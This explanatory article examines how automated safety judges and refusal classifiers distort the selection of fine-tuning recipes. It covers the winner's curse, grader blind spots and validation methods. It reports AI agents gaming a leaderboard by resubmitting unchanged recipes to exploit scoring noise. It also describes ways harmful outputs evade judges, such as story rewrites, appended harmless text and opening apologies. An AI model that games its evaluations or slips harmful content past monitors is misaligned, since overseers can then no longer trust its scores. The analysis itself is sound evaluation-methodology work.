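# Goodhart effects when automated judges and safety classifiers select among fine-tuning recipes

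## Recipe sweeps, automated graders and Goodhart's law

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a comparatively small dataset to change how it behaves, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests or stop flattering its users. A *recipe* is the complete specification of a fine-tuning run, covering its data, training objective, loss weights and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Developers seldom know in advance which recipe will work, so they run a *sweep*, in which they train and score many recipes and keep the best. People cannot read the outputs of hundreds of models, so developers score them with a *grader*, meaning any automated scorer of a model's outputs.

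The developer wants the winning recipe to have *true quality*, such as safe and helpful behaviour in deployment, but the grader only approximates it. The top-ranked recipe got there partly because it is good, partly because it was lucky, and partly because the grader's mistakes favour its outputs. This family of effects is usually called Goodhart's law. Anyone who runs a sweep or judges its result needs to know how large the effect is and what reduces it.

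### A sweep run by AI agents

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for recipes that reduce a known fault in a small open model. Anthropic released their study in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (the web version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The researchers covered ten faults, which they call alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, and paired each with a target model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters that still had room to improve.

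Five agents work on one failure in parallel. Each agent reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier results, ranks a few candidate recipes and writes up its top choice. A monitoring model checks the code against the rules. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sends the weights to a separate evaluator, which scores them on three to five safety benchmarks and combines the results into one number. This score goes on the leaderboard with a copy of the code, so the other agents can build on it. The loop repeats for up to 48 hours, or until scores stop rising, and a typical search ends with roughly 150 scored recipes.

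The deception search illustrates how much a single recipe specifies. It tried to train Gemma-2-2B not to state things under pressure that it knows to be false. The winning recipe built about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples, mostly from the model's own answers. It paired prompts containing a planted falsehood with otherwise identical prompts containing the truth, to teach the model to correct the falsehood and accept the truth. It then trained a small add-on set of weights in the attention layers for one pass at a fixed learning rate. According to Anthropic's summary, the search made more than 150 attempts, and the best closed 82% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. At the end of any sweep, a developer has to ask how much of a gain like this is true quality.

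### What the graders do

Chen and colleagues sort the scorers of their safety benchmarks into three kinds. Rule-based scorers check whether the output matches a reference answer, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to different answers. Judge-based scorers use another language model to grade a free-form response. Trajectory-based scorers grade the whole transcript of a multi-turn exchange with the target model.

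A *refusal classifier*, which labels a response as a refusal or as compliance with a request, can belong to any of these kinds. A list of stock refusal phrases is a rule. A small model fine-tuned to label responses is a judge, and so is a large general model with a written rubric. HarmBench, one of the jailbreak benchmarks in the study, normally uses a fine-tuned judge. Where a fine-tuned judge made a benchmark too slow, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a stronger general model after verifying that the replacement reproduced the original grading. The check is reasonable, but a replacement that passes it also reproduces the original judge's errors.

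In the web version of the study, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, while the preprint refers only to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance. The preprint's wording is safer because a benchmark graded by a language model is about as fallible as that model, even though fixing the benchmark beforehand stops anyone from changing the standard later.

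### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it for control. The better-known version, which came later, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that explain why this happens and that often occur together.

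*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever the measure is imperfect. Write the score as M = G + noise, where G is the goal. A recipe with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a lot of favourable noise, so we should expect its true quality to be lower than its score. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance across recipes, then on average half of a recipe's lead over the mean score is noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable. It is also mild, because under these assumptions the top scorer still has the highest expected quality.

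That reassurance depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with lower quality among the highest scorers. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the noise in a real sweep cannot literally follow a power law. The practical equivalent is a sweep in which most recipes receive roughly accurate scores and a few broken ones receive very high scores.

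*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. The relation may have been only an approximation that was good enough over the observed range, or a different process may take over past some boundary. Chen and colleagues guarded against an instance of this in searches on larger models. A transcript with nothing objectionable in it is a fair sign of safety in an ordinary model, but a model that training has made incoherent also produces nothing objectionable, and a judge will rate it harmless. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt.

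*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. Suppose that in a developer's existing models, responses that open with an apology usually withhold the harmful content, because a general disposition to refuse produces both. A recipe that fine-tunes the model on apologetic openings changes the openings but not the disposition. The refusal classifier's score rises, while the rest of the response stays the same. The developer may have measured a real correlation accurately, but the training broke it.

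*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. An agent whose task is to climb a leaderboard has a comparable incentive. The most common form of cheating that Chen and colleagues caught was an agent resubmitting an unchanged recipe in case the scorer's variance produced a higher number. Resubmitting only adds more draws of noise, so the underlying mechanism is regressional Goodhart, which the agent exploits deliberately.

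### Selection as optimization

Goodhart effects can arise even when no model trains on a grader's scores. Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions do not mention gradients, although "optimizing against" a grader usually suggests gradient training in machine learning. In their basic set-up, somebody keeps whatever scores above a threshold on the metric, which is enough to produce the regressional and extremal forms. Keeping the top entry of a leaderboard is the same operation with a very high threshold.

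Direct evidence comes from best-of-n sampling, a smaller-scale version of the procedure. A model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model (a network trained to predict which responses people prefer) scores them, and the system returns the highest scorer without changing any weights. A sweep is best-of-n with recipes in place of responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model, using a larger model's score as a stand-in for true quality. Under both procedures, the larger model's score first rose and later fell as optimization continued. Gao and colleagues also observe that ordinary overfitting fits the pattern of Goodhart's law, since the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal includes performance outside it. In a sweep, that sample is the *selection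 set*, the prompts on which the developer scores recipes to choose among them.

Pressure on a grader can act within a training run or across runs. Within a run, training uses the grader's score as a reward or as a label on the training data. Across runs, the developer uses the score only to decide which finished model to keep. In Chen and colleagues' main searches, pressure on the benchmark graders acted almost entirely across runs. The rules barred recipes from using evaluation data in any form and from taking data or labels from a larger model. Many recipes did filter their own training examples with simple rule checks, which served as small graders, but these were separate from the benchmark graders that ranked the recipes.

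There is some dispute about how much it matters whether a misalignment detector is used in training or only to check finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares the choice to looking for a French speaker on the street. If you ask passers-by to translate a phrase without warning, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you instead put up a poster announcing the phrase and a prize of a million pounds, the next passer-by will look up the translation and collect the prize, whether or not they speak French. Training on a detector is like putting up the poster, and checking finished models with it is like asking without warning. The post grants that a weak detector achieves little either way. If 1% of candidate models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass, Bayes' rule puts the chance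 that a passing model is aligned at about 2%. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to the clean division between training and checking. It argues that training objectives already contain many things that correlate with alignment, so the useful decision is which proxies to train on and which to hold back.

The distinction seems sound for a sweep whose recipes a developer fixed before seeing any scores. It is weaker when agents propose recipes one after another. Each agent in the Anthropic study knew the names of the scored benchmarks and the target model's starting score on each, had a one-line hint about how to improve each score, and saw separate results for each benchmark after every attempt. Later recipes built on earlier ones that had scored well, so the process was closer to iterative optimization than to choosing from a fixed set. Although no gradient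 passed through the graders, information about them still reached the next round of training data.

### Chance error and blind spots

A score can be wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. Chance error comes from the particular prompts in the selection set, randomness in the model's responses and the judge's grades, and the random seed of the training run, which determines things like the order of the data. More prompts, repeated grading and more seeds reduce it. The other kind of error comes from a *blind spot*, a kind of output that a grader scores wrongly every time, and more test prompts don't correct it.

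Suppose a recipe produces a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and, in another 10% of cases, apologises and then complies. If the refusal classifier counts every apology as a refusal, the model's expected score is 90%. With 200 prompts, about the average size of a benchmark in Chen and colleagues' study, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points. With 20,000 prompts it falls to about 0.2, but the expected score is still 10 points above the true refusal rate.

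Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They call the winning score "biased upwards" because it is the maximum of roughly 150 noisy evaluations. They also describe their evaluations as only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, a problem that repeating the evaluations would not fix. Before admitting a benchmark, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand. This is good practice, but if a blind spot affects one response in twenty, a random batch of 25 will contain no instance of it more than a quarter of the time. The inspection also comes before the search, so it cannot cover kinds of output that only later recipes produce.

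Regressional Goodhart effects can come from a grader's blind spots as well as from chance. The noise term in M = G + noise is whatever separates the score from the goal, and part of it may be a fixed quirk of the grader that happens to favour some recipes. A judge that overrates long answers, for example, will favour wordy recipes on fresh prompts too. The form of Goodhart's law describes how selection turns an error into a bad choice, but whether more prompts would help depends on where the error comes from.

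### KL divergence

Researchers usually measure how far a recipe has moved a model with the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, averaged over the outputs the new model produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

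Consider a model that opens its response to a certain prompt with an apology half the time, and does so 90% of the time after fine-tuning. There are two outcomes, and the divergence of the new model from the old is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

The divergence would be zero if the model had not changed. It is not symmetric, since the divergence of the new model from the old is 0.37 and that of the old from the new is about 0.51. It also doesn't measure whether the change was good. It is 0.37 whether the extra apologies precede real refusals or full compliance.

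The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling has an exact formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which Gao and colleagues use to plot sampling and reinforcement learning on the same axis. Applied to a sweep, it gives about 4.0 nats for keeping the best of 150 recipes, and each doubling of the number of recipes adds about 0.7. The formula assumes independent draws from one fixed pool, and agents that copy each other's code violate that assumption. The result also measures a shift in which recipe is chosen, whereas the apology example measures a shift in a model's text, so the two numbers are not comparable. Even for a single model's text, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A change unrelated to the reward can add a lot of divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with very little divergence.

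## What judges and refusal classifiers get wrong consistently

A grader can make many mistakes and still rank recipes correctly. Suppose a judge misses a fraction m of harmful responses and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones. If a recipe's model responds harmfully at a true rate p, the judge will on average report a rate of

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − m − f).

When m and f are the same for every recipe and add up to less than 1, the reported rate rises linearly with the true rate, so the errors shrink the differences between recipes without changing their order. Apart from chance, the order changes only when the error rates differ between recipes. Blind spots make these rates differ because some recipes produce the misjudged outputs more often than others. For each error below, the developer therefore needs to know whether fine-tuning could make the outputs that trigger it more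 common.

### Refusal wording and what comes after it

The simplest refusal classifier is a list of phrases. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of models refusing to help people defend computer systems, counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase like "I'm unable to". Three of its researchers labelled 200 responses by hand. The classifier matched their majority label on 80.0% of the responses and flagged more refusals than they did. Phrase matching did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it matched a human consensus on 90.0% of responses, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, an open model fine-tuned to moderate content. The disputed responses asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then offered partial help.

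Pooled precision can hide large differences between models. For *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a coder read all 67 responses that a refusal filter had flagged and confirmed 63 of them, a precision of 0.94. All 54 matches at the very start of a response were real refusals. The four mistakes were refusal phrases in the middle of substantive answers. All 63 real refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1. The filter flagged one response each from Gemma 3 and Mistral, and it was wrong both times. Two responses are too few to estimate the filter's precision on those models, but they show why the pooled figure may not hold for a given model, or for a given recipe in a sweep.

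Matching only the opening of a response avoids those false alarms but misses some refusals that begin like compliance, such as one that offers help with creative writing and then declines to produce fake reviews. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) lists 31 prompts where its detector, which matches opening phrases, missed a refusal of this kind. In 29 of them the model declined before giving any of the requested content. These were only 4.3% of the detector's misses, so the problem is small, at least for the models in that study.

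The reverse case, an opening refusal followed by the harmful content, is worse for a safety sweep. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) calls it "safety-washed compliance" and labels 7,376 responses with Claude Opus 4.7, using written rulings first tried on a pilot set of 100. The rulings count a disclaimer followed by usable harmful content as compliance, and an on-topic answer without the usable specifics as refusal. A reply that asks for missing information after a harmless request is labelled ambiguous. Rulings like these are worth writing before a sweep begins, because they settle the cases on which graders otherwise disagree.

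A language-model judge can give too much weight to the opening of a response. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this on 11 judges with 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts. In one test, each judge compared the safety of a response and an otherwise identical copy that began with an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. Each judge's score was how often it preferred the apologetic copy minus how often it preferred the original. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 points out of a possible 100, GPT-4o scored 83, and seven other judges scored between 39 and 76. Command R Plus was almost neutral at −2, while the smaller Command R more often preferred the original, scoring −49.

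Their other test is closer to a comparison of recipes. They took responses from two different models, added an apology to all of one model's responses, and measured how far that model's win rate moved. The shift exceeded 2 points for nine of the 11 judges and reached 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo. These shifts are much smaller than in the first test, presumably because real differences between the responses also affect the judge's choice, but they are still large enough to reorder recipes with similar scores. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a developer can't assume that from high agreement with human labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher agreement were not reliably more robust. The apology test needs no human labels, so it is easy to repeat on whichever judge will score the sweep.

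### Refusals of harmless requests

A refusal classifier can label every response correctly and still mislead a developer. If the selection set contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A more accurate classifier would not fix this, because the error comes from the missing harmless requests. Developers usually add some, along with a gate, which is a pass-or-fail limit on a side effect such as refusing harmless requests.

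A related error comes from the definition of harm a judge learns in training. Safety policies vary, and developers usually write theirs into the judge's prompt. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges, three of them fine-tuned for safety work, follow such instructions. They kept the request fixed, changed the written policy, and counted how often the verdict changed. For example, they declared sexual content acceptable or neutral information about violence unsafe. The judges mostly kept to the definition from their training.

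The judges were better at using new facts. On 194 prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. So a developer can tell a judge what a new word means, but is less likely to change what it considers unsafe. In most of these tests, the judges classified only users' requests, although Alloula and colleagues report consistent results when the judges also saw responses.

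This matters when the developer's policy is more permissive than the judge's training. Suppose the policy allows frank information about drug use for journalists. The judge may keep marking answers that follow the policy as unsafe, so a recipe that refuses the same requests will score higher. Spelling out the policy in the rubric is still sensible, but the developer should check on a few dozen borderline cases that the judge's verdicts change when the stated policy changes.

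### Error rates under changed style and under attack

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (*Know Thy Judge*, 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 responses from an existing dataset. Three people had labelled half of these harmful by majority vote. The researchers had another language model rewrite the responses as bullet points, formal news or stories. A human annotator relabelled the rewritten versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed which responses were harmful. In a separate test, the researchers added harmless text around the original responses without removing anything.

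| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Missed when rewritten as a story | Missed with long harmless text appended | Missed with harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 22% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

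With only 50 harmful responses, each mistake changes the miss rate by 2 points, and the HarmBench judge's 12% is consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 24%. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. The large differences are much larger than chance would explain, and they show that accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't reliably predict accuracy on unusual ones. WildGuard had the best baseline result but missed every harmful response when enough harmless text surrounded it.

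The story rewrite is the more worrying result for a sweep because nobody designed it to fool a judge. It also lowered the HarmBench judge's false alarm rate from 22% to 14%. If a model responds harmfully half the time, the formula above gives a measured rate of 55% for ordinary responses and 39% for the same content written as stories. A recipe that only made the model's writing more literary would therefore appear to lower the harmful response rate by 16 percentage points.

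*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges were, on average, little better than guessing at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. The study ran five kinds of jailbreak attack on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each model and attack, average accuracy across four judges was 53% or 57% (the study gives both figures). The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests and on 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Moving the decision threshold would not have helped much. For a judge called JailJudge, the probability of scoring a random harmful output above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on the Llama model, where 0.5 is guessing.

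These error rates apply only to outputs that another grader, the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge, had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers labelled no others. The sample therefore excludes the plain refusals that any judge would get right, as well as any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed. The study shows that judges struggle to tell which flagged outputs are really harmful. By its counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged outputs as harmful and 5,205 as harmless (the percentages printed beside the counts are the wrong way round), so about four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

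One attack in the same study tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Most of its apparent successes were the judge's false alarms. A sweep instead keeps the recipe whose outputs look safest, so it tends to favor recipes whose harmful outputs the judge misses.

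Published error rates also depend on the benchmark's labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews 1,420 disagreements between its guard model and a benchmark. When the model classified content as safe and the benchmark labeled it harmful, the paper judges the benchmark's label to be wrong 77% of the time, compared with only 3% in the opposite direction. The 77% may be too high, because the developers were assessing their own model against their own policy. Even so, a developer who takes a guard model's miss rate from a public benchmark should first relabel a sample of the apparent misses, since some will be harmless under the developer's own policy.

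### Length, surface quality and model family

In safety work, the evidence that judges favour long answers is mixed. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reworded responses to be longer with the same meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points, and in direct comparisons most judges that had a preference preferred the shorter version. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that extra length did not raise scores when judges graded answers against a rubric. But when Eiras and colleagues appended more and more harmless text to harmful responses, the HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 94%. The results probably differ because appended text dilutes the harmful content, whereas rewording spreads that content through the longer response. A recipe that trains a model to wrap every answer in caveats and background would be closer to appending.

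Tidy presentation can hide faults as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of automated prompt optimization for contract review and code assessment. The judges gave too much credit for clean structure and descriptive comments and too little weight to defects that would appear only when the code ran. In Wahi's most useful example for safety sweeps, an optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, so the judge returned prose without scores. The evaluation code silently filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5. This default happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the broken prompt. A safety evaluation that counts an unreadable verdict as "not harmful" has the same flaw and will favor any recipe whose outputs disrupt the judge's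 format. Developers should count unreadable verdicts separately for each recipe.

Judges may also prefer text from their own model family. This is hard to measure because a judge might be right that models in its family write better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge one another's responses to 194 general prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Write a judge's average support for a candidate family as 0.5 + b + g, where b is the candidate's general strength and g is the effect specific to that judge and candidate. The obvious test compares a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Because the b terms sum to zero across candidates, and so do the g terms, the difference is 4/3 × (b + g), so a strong family looks biased even if g is zero. A better test keeps the candidate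 fixed and compares its own-family judge with the other judges, which cancels b and leaves 4/3 × g.

Before the correction, Qwen seemed to favour its own family by 16.0 points and Yi not at all. With the correction, both favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Familiarity may explain much of this bias. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability per token to text from its own family, and including this in the statistical model cut the family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, and Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the bias.

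Other studies disagree about how common the problem is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found own-family bias even with objective criteria. In the worst case, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to overrate its own outputs than those of unrelated models. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* compared GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 and found no such bias. Its figures average 0.869 for own-family scores and 0.874 for cross-family scores, although a test with one model per family can't rule much out. In safety evaluation, *CAREBench* (2026) regraded responses from a child-safety benchmark with each of its judges separately and saw no strong own-family pattern except with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the least stable judge and agreed least with people.

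A judge's bias toward a model family matters less for most sweeps than for leaderboards. Every recipe in such a sweep starts from the same base model, so a fixed bonus for that model's family raises all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A recipe could still distort the ranking if it makes the model write more like the judge, most obviously by training on text that the judge or a sibling model wrote. Chen and colleagues' ban on data from larger models prevents this.

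### Testing a grader at the level at which it will choose

Researchers usually validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a large pool of responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this can badly mislead. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate responses to each. A fixed version of GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. The correlation fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which left only the differences between responses to the same prompt.

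Best-of-four selection depends on the lower figure. Landesberg measures the value of this selection by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves. The judge's recovery was 21.0%. If random choice gave an average quality of 0.60 and perfect choice gave 0.80, this judge's choices would average about 0.64. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time.

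The overall correlation looked better because prompts differ a lot in difficulty. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. When both scorers mark down every answer to a hard question, their correlation rises, but this doesn't help in choosing among the answers. The correlation also rose, from 0.47 to 0.82, when Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt. Recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at separating the good responses. Recalibrating the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but left recovery almost unchanged, as one would expect from an adjustment that keeps scores in the same order.

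Part of the problem was that the judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the pairs it had to separate were tied. Landesberg therefore tried asking it directly which of two responses was better. On 7,000 matched pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though both recovery figures include 500 easy pairs. In a stricter best-of-four test that compared every pair and accounted for token use, pairwise judging did worse than separate scores. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the responses. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two responses swapped places, so a developer who uses pairwise judging needs to run both orders.

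The 21.0% figure doesn't predict how well a judge would choose among recipes in a sweep. A best-of-four system chooses separately for every prompt, whereas a developer averages each recipe's scores over the whole selection set and chooses once. If every recipe faces the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty cancel. Ties also matter less, because a recipe that is better on one prompt in ten and tied on the rest still gets a higher average. A judge that is nearly useless for choosing a response could therefore be adequate for choosing a recipe.

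But the 0.47 doesn't carry over either, since much of it reflects differences in difficulty that don't affect the choice of recipe. The relevant correlation is between recipes' average scores and their true quality. Blind spots limit this correlation however many prompts the developer uses. Suppose true quality varies across recipes with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the grader's consistent errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 3. With unlimited prompts, the correlation is 5/√(5² + 3²), or about 0.86. Among a group of leading recipes whose true quality has a standard deviation of only 2 points, it is 2/√(2² + 3²), or about 0.55. As with Landesberg's unhelpful responses, including many failed recipes will make the grader look better than it is at choosing among the leaders.

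A sound test therefore uses outputs from the sweep itself. The developer samples responses to the same prompts from the starting model and several leading recipes, and people label them without seeing the grader's verdict or the recipe's name. For each recipe, the developer then subtracts the people's average score from the grader's average on the same responses. If the grader and the people disagree on 10% of responses, about equally in both directions, the standard error of this difference is roughly 4.5 points with 50 responses and 2.2 points with 200. Close comparisons need the larger number, so it is better to use 1,000 labels on five models with 200 responses each than on 20 models with 50. The sample should include responses that the grader passed as well as ones it flagged, since a sweep for safety is most likely to exploit unsafe responses that the grader misses.

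### Searching against a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues showed how narrow a successful search can be by giving each search a single benchmark. Their main searches scored each recipe by the geometric mean of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a recipe scored zero if any one benchmark did not improve.

The first run concerned prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. One team of agents saw scores only from the Open Prompt Injection benchmark. Chen and colleagues retrained a model with the winning recipe and tested it on the other prompt injection benchmarks. It closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on the team's benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. The negative figure means the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

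They then repeated the experiment for jailbreaks at a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents worked on Phi-4-mini. One team received scores from HarmBench, one from JailbreakBench and one from StrongREJECT. Together they proposed 1,188 recipes and trained and scored 453, of which 405 stayed within the limits on lost capability and on refusing harmless requests. The median agent's best recipe closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Almost none of this improvement carried over to three scores that each team had not seen. The mean change for each team's winning recipe was within 0.03 of zero, with one score rising and two falling.

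That mean is hard to interpret because one of the three unseen scores was the share of harmless prompts the model answers. A recipe that simply made the model refuse more could gain on jailbreaks, lose on harmless prompts, and still have a mean near zero. The pattern of one rise and two falls is more informative, because it means no team's winner improved on both of the jailbreak benchmarks it had not seen.

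The experiment also shows how much a recipe can raise its safety score by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, the recipes that failed the over-refusal limit closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless prompts, although the limit required 58%. Without that limit, a developer who picked the top-scoring recipe would very probably have chosen a model that refuses almost everything.

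The experiment as a whole doesn't establish that searches exploit graders' errors, because the benchmarks differ in their harmful requests and in the attacks that disguise them, as well as in their graders. A recipe could teach a model to resist one kind of disguise but not another, and a grader that scored this correctly would be recording a real but narrow improvement. The over-refusal figures are not evidence of misread outputs either, since those models did refuse, and the benchmarks had no way to penalize refusals of harmless requests. Some of the winners' lead on their own benchmarks will also be luck. Chen and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion that a search should use as many benchmarks as possible, which holds whichever explanation is right.

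### Rescoring the same outputs with a different grader

To isolate the grader's contribution, a developer has to save the winning and starting models' responses on the selection set and rescore those same responses with a different grader. This requires no retraining, so it takes little work compared with the sweep.

In a hypothetical case, the original grader rates the starting model safe on 40% of prompts and the winner on 85%, while the second grader gives 38% and 60% for the same responses. The gain is 45 points under one grader and 22 under the other, so about half of it depends on the grader. The starting model needs rescoring too, because a second grader that was merely stricter would lower both models' scores and might leave the gain intact. If the gain held up under rescoring but disappeared on a different benchmark, the recipe was probably narrow or lucky. More varied prompts, but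 not a better grader, would help with a narrow recipe.

The second grader should work differently from the first. Two phrase lists will tend to make the same mistakes, but a judge from another family with a written rubric is a reasonable check on a fine-tuned classifier. The second grader also has to be accurate enough to be useful. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite re-judged every counsellor turn that GPT-4o-mini had already labelled harmful or not. The two graders agreed on about 60% of turns for two of the eight counsellor models, and on between 46% and 57% for five others. The study found no sign of own-family bias and attributed the disagreement to real differences in how the counsellor models behave. That explanation is hard to accept, since both graders read the same turns. If two graders agree on only half of a set of yes-or-no labels,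 at least one of them is wrong on at least a quarter of the set.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong, so people need to label a sample of the disputed responses from both the winner and the starting model. If the original grader is usually wrong on the winner's disputed responses and usually right on the starting model's, the search has found a blind spot in that grader, and reading those responses will normally reveal it. Rescoring can't detect an error that both graders make, so the sample should also include some responses on which they agree.

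## How chance inflates the score of the winning recipe

Even a grader with no blind spots would overrate the winner of a sweep, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value. The size of the effect depends on how many recipes are compared, how much they differ in quality and how noisy their scores are.

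### The winner's curse in a sweep of 150 recipes

Suppose a developer scores K recipes, and write the score of recipe k as

m_k = μ + t_k + ε_k.

Here μ is the average true quality of the recipes, t_k is the amount by which recipe k is truly better or worse than that average, and ε_k is its chance error. Across recipes, t_k has a standard deviation of s and ε_k has a standard deviation of e. If both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other and from one recipe to the next, the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The winner's score then exceeds the average by an expected

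κ_K × √(s² + e²),

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 recipes, 1.77 for 16 and 2.65 for 150.

Only part of this lead reflects true quality. The best estimate of t_k is the score's lead over the average multiplied by s²/(s² + e²), the share of the scores' variance that comes from true quality. This fraction is the same for the winner as for any other recipe, because when errors are independent the other scores give no information about the winner's luck. The rest of the lead, κ_K × e²/√(s² + e²), is inflation.

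Suppose 150 recipes have true safety scores that average 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each recipe is tested on 200 prompts, the chance error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The winning recipe would score about 80.1%. Only 28% of its lead over the average is real, so its true score is about 72.8%.

| Evaluation | Standard deviation of scores | Share of lead that is real | Winner's measured score | Winner's true quality |
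|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts | 3.8 points | 28% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| 2,000 prompts | 2.2 points | 79% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| 2,000 prompts, with blind spots | 3.0 points | 44% | 78.0% | 73.5% |
| Unlimited prompts, with blind spots | 2.8 points | 50% | 77.5% | 73.7% |

With 2,000 prompts, the winning score falls by about four points, while the winner's true quality rises by about two. A developer who moves to a larger selection set should therefore expect to choose a better recipe but see a lower winning score.

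Chance inflates the winning score even in small sweeps. With 10 recipes tested on 200 prompts, the inflation is 4.2 points, compared with 7.3 for 150 recipes. Doubling the sweep to 300 recipes adds only about 0.6 points.

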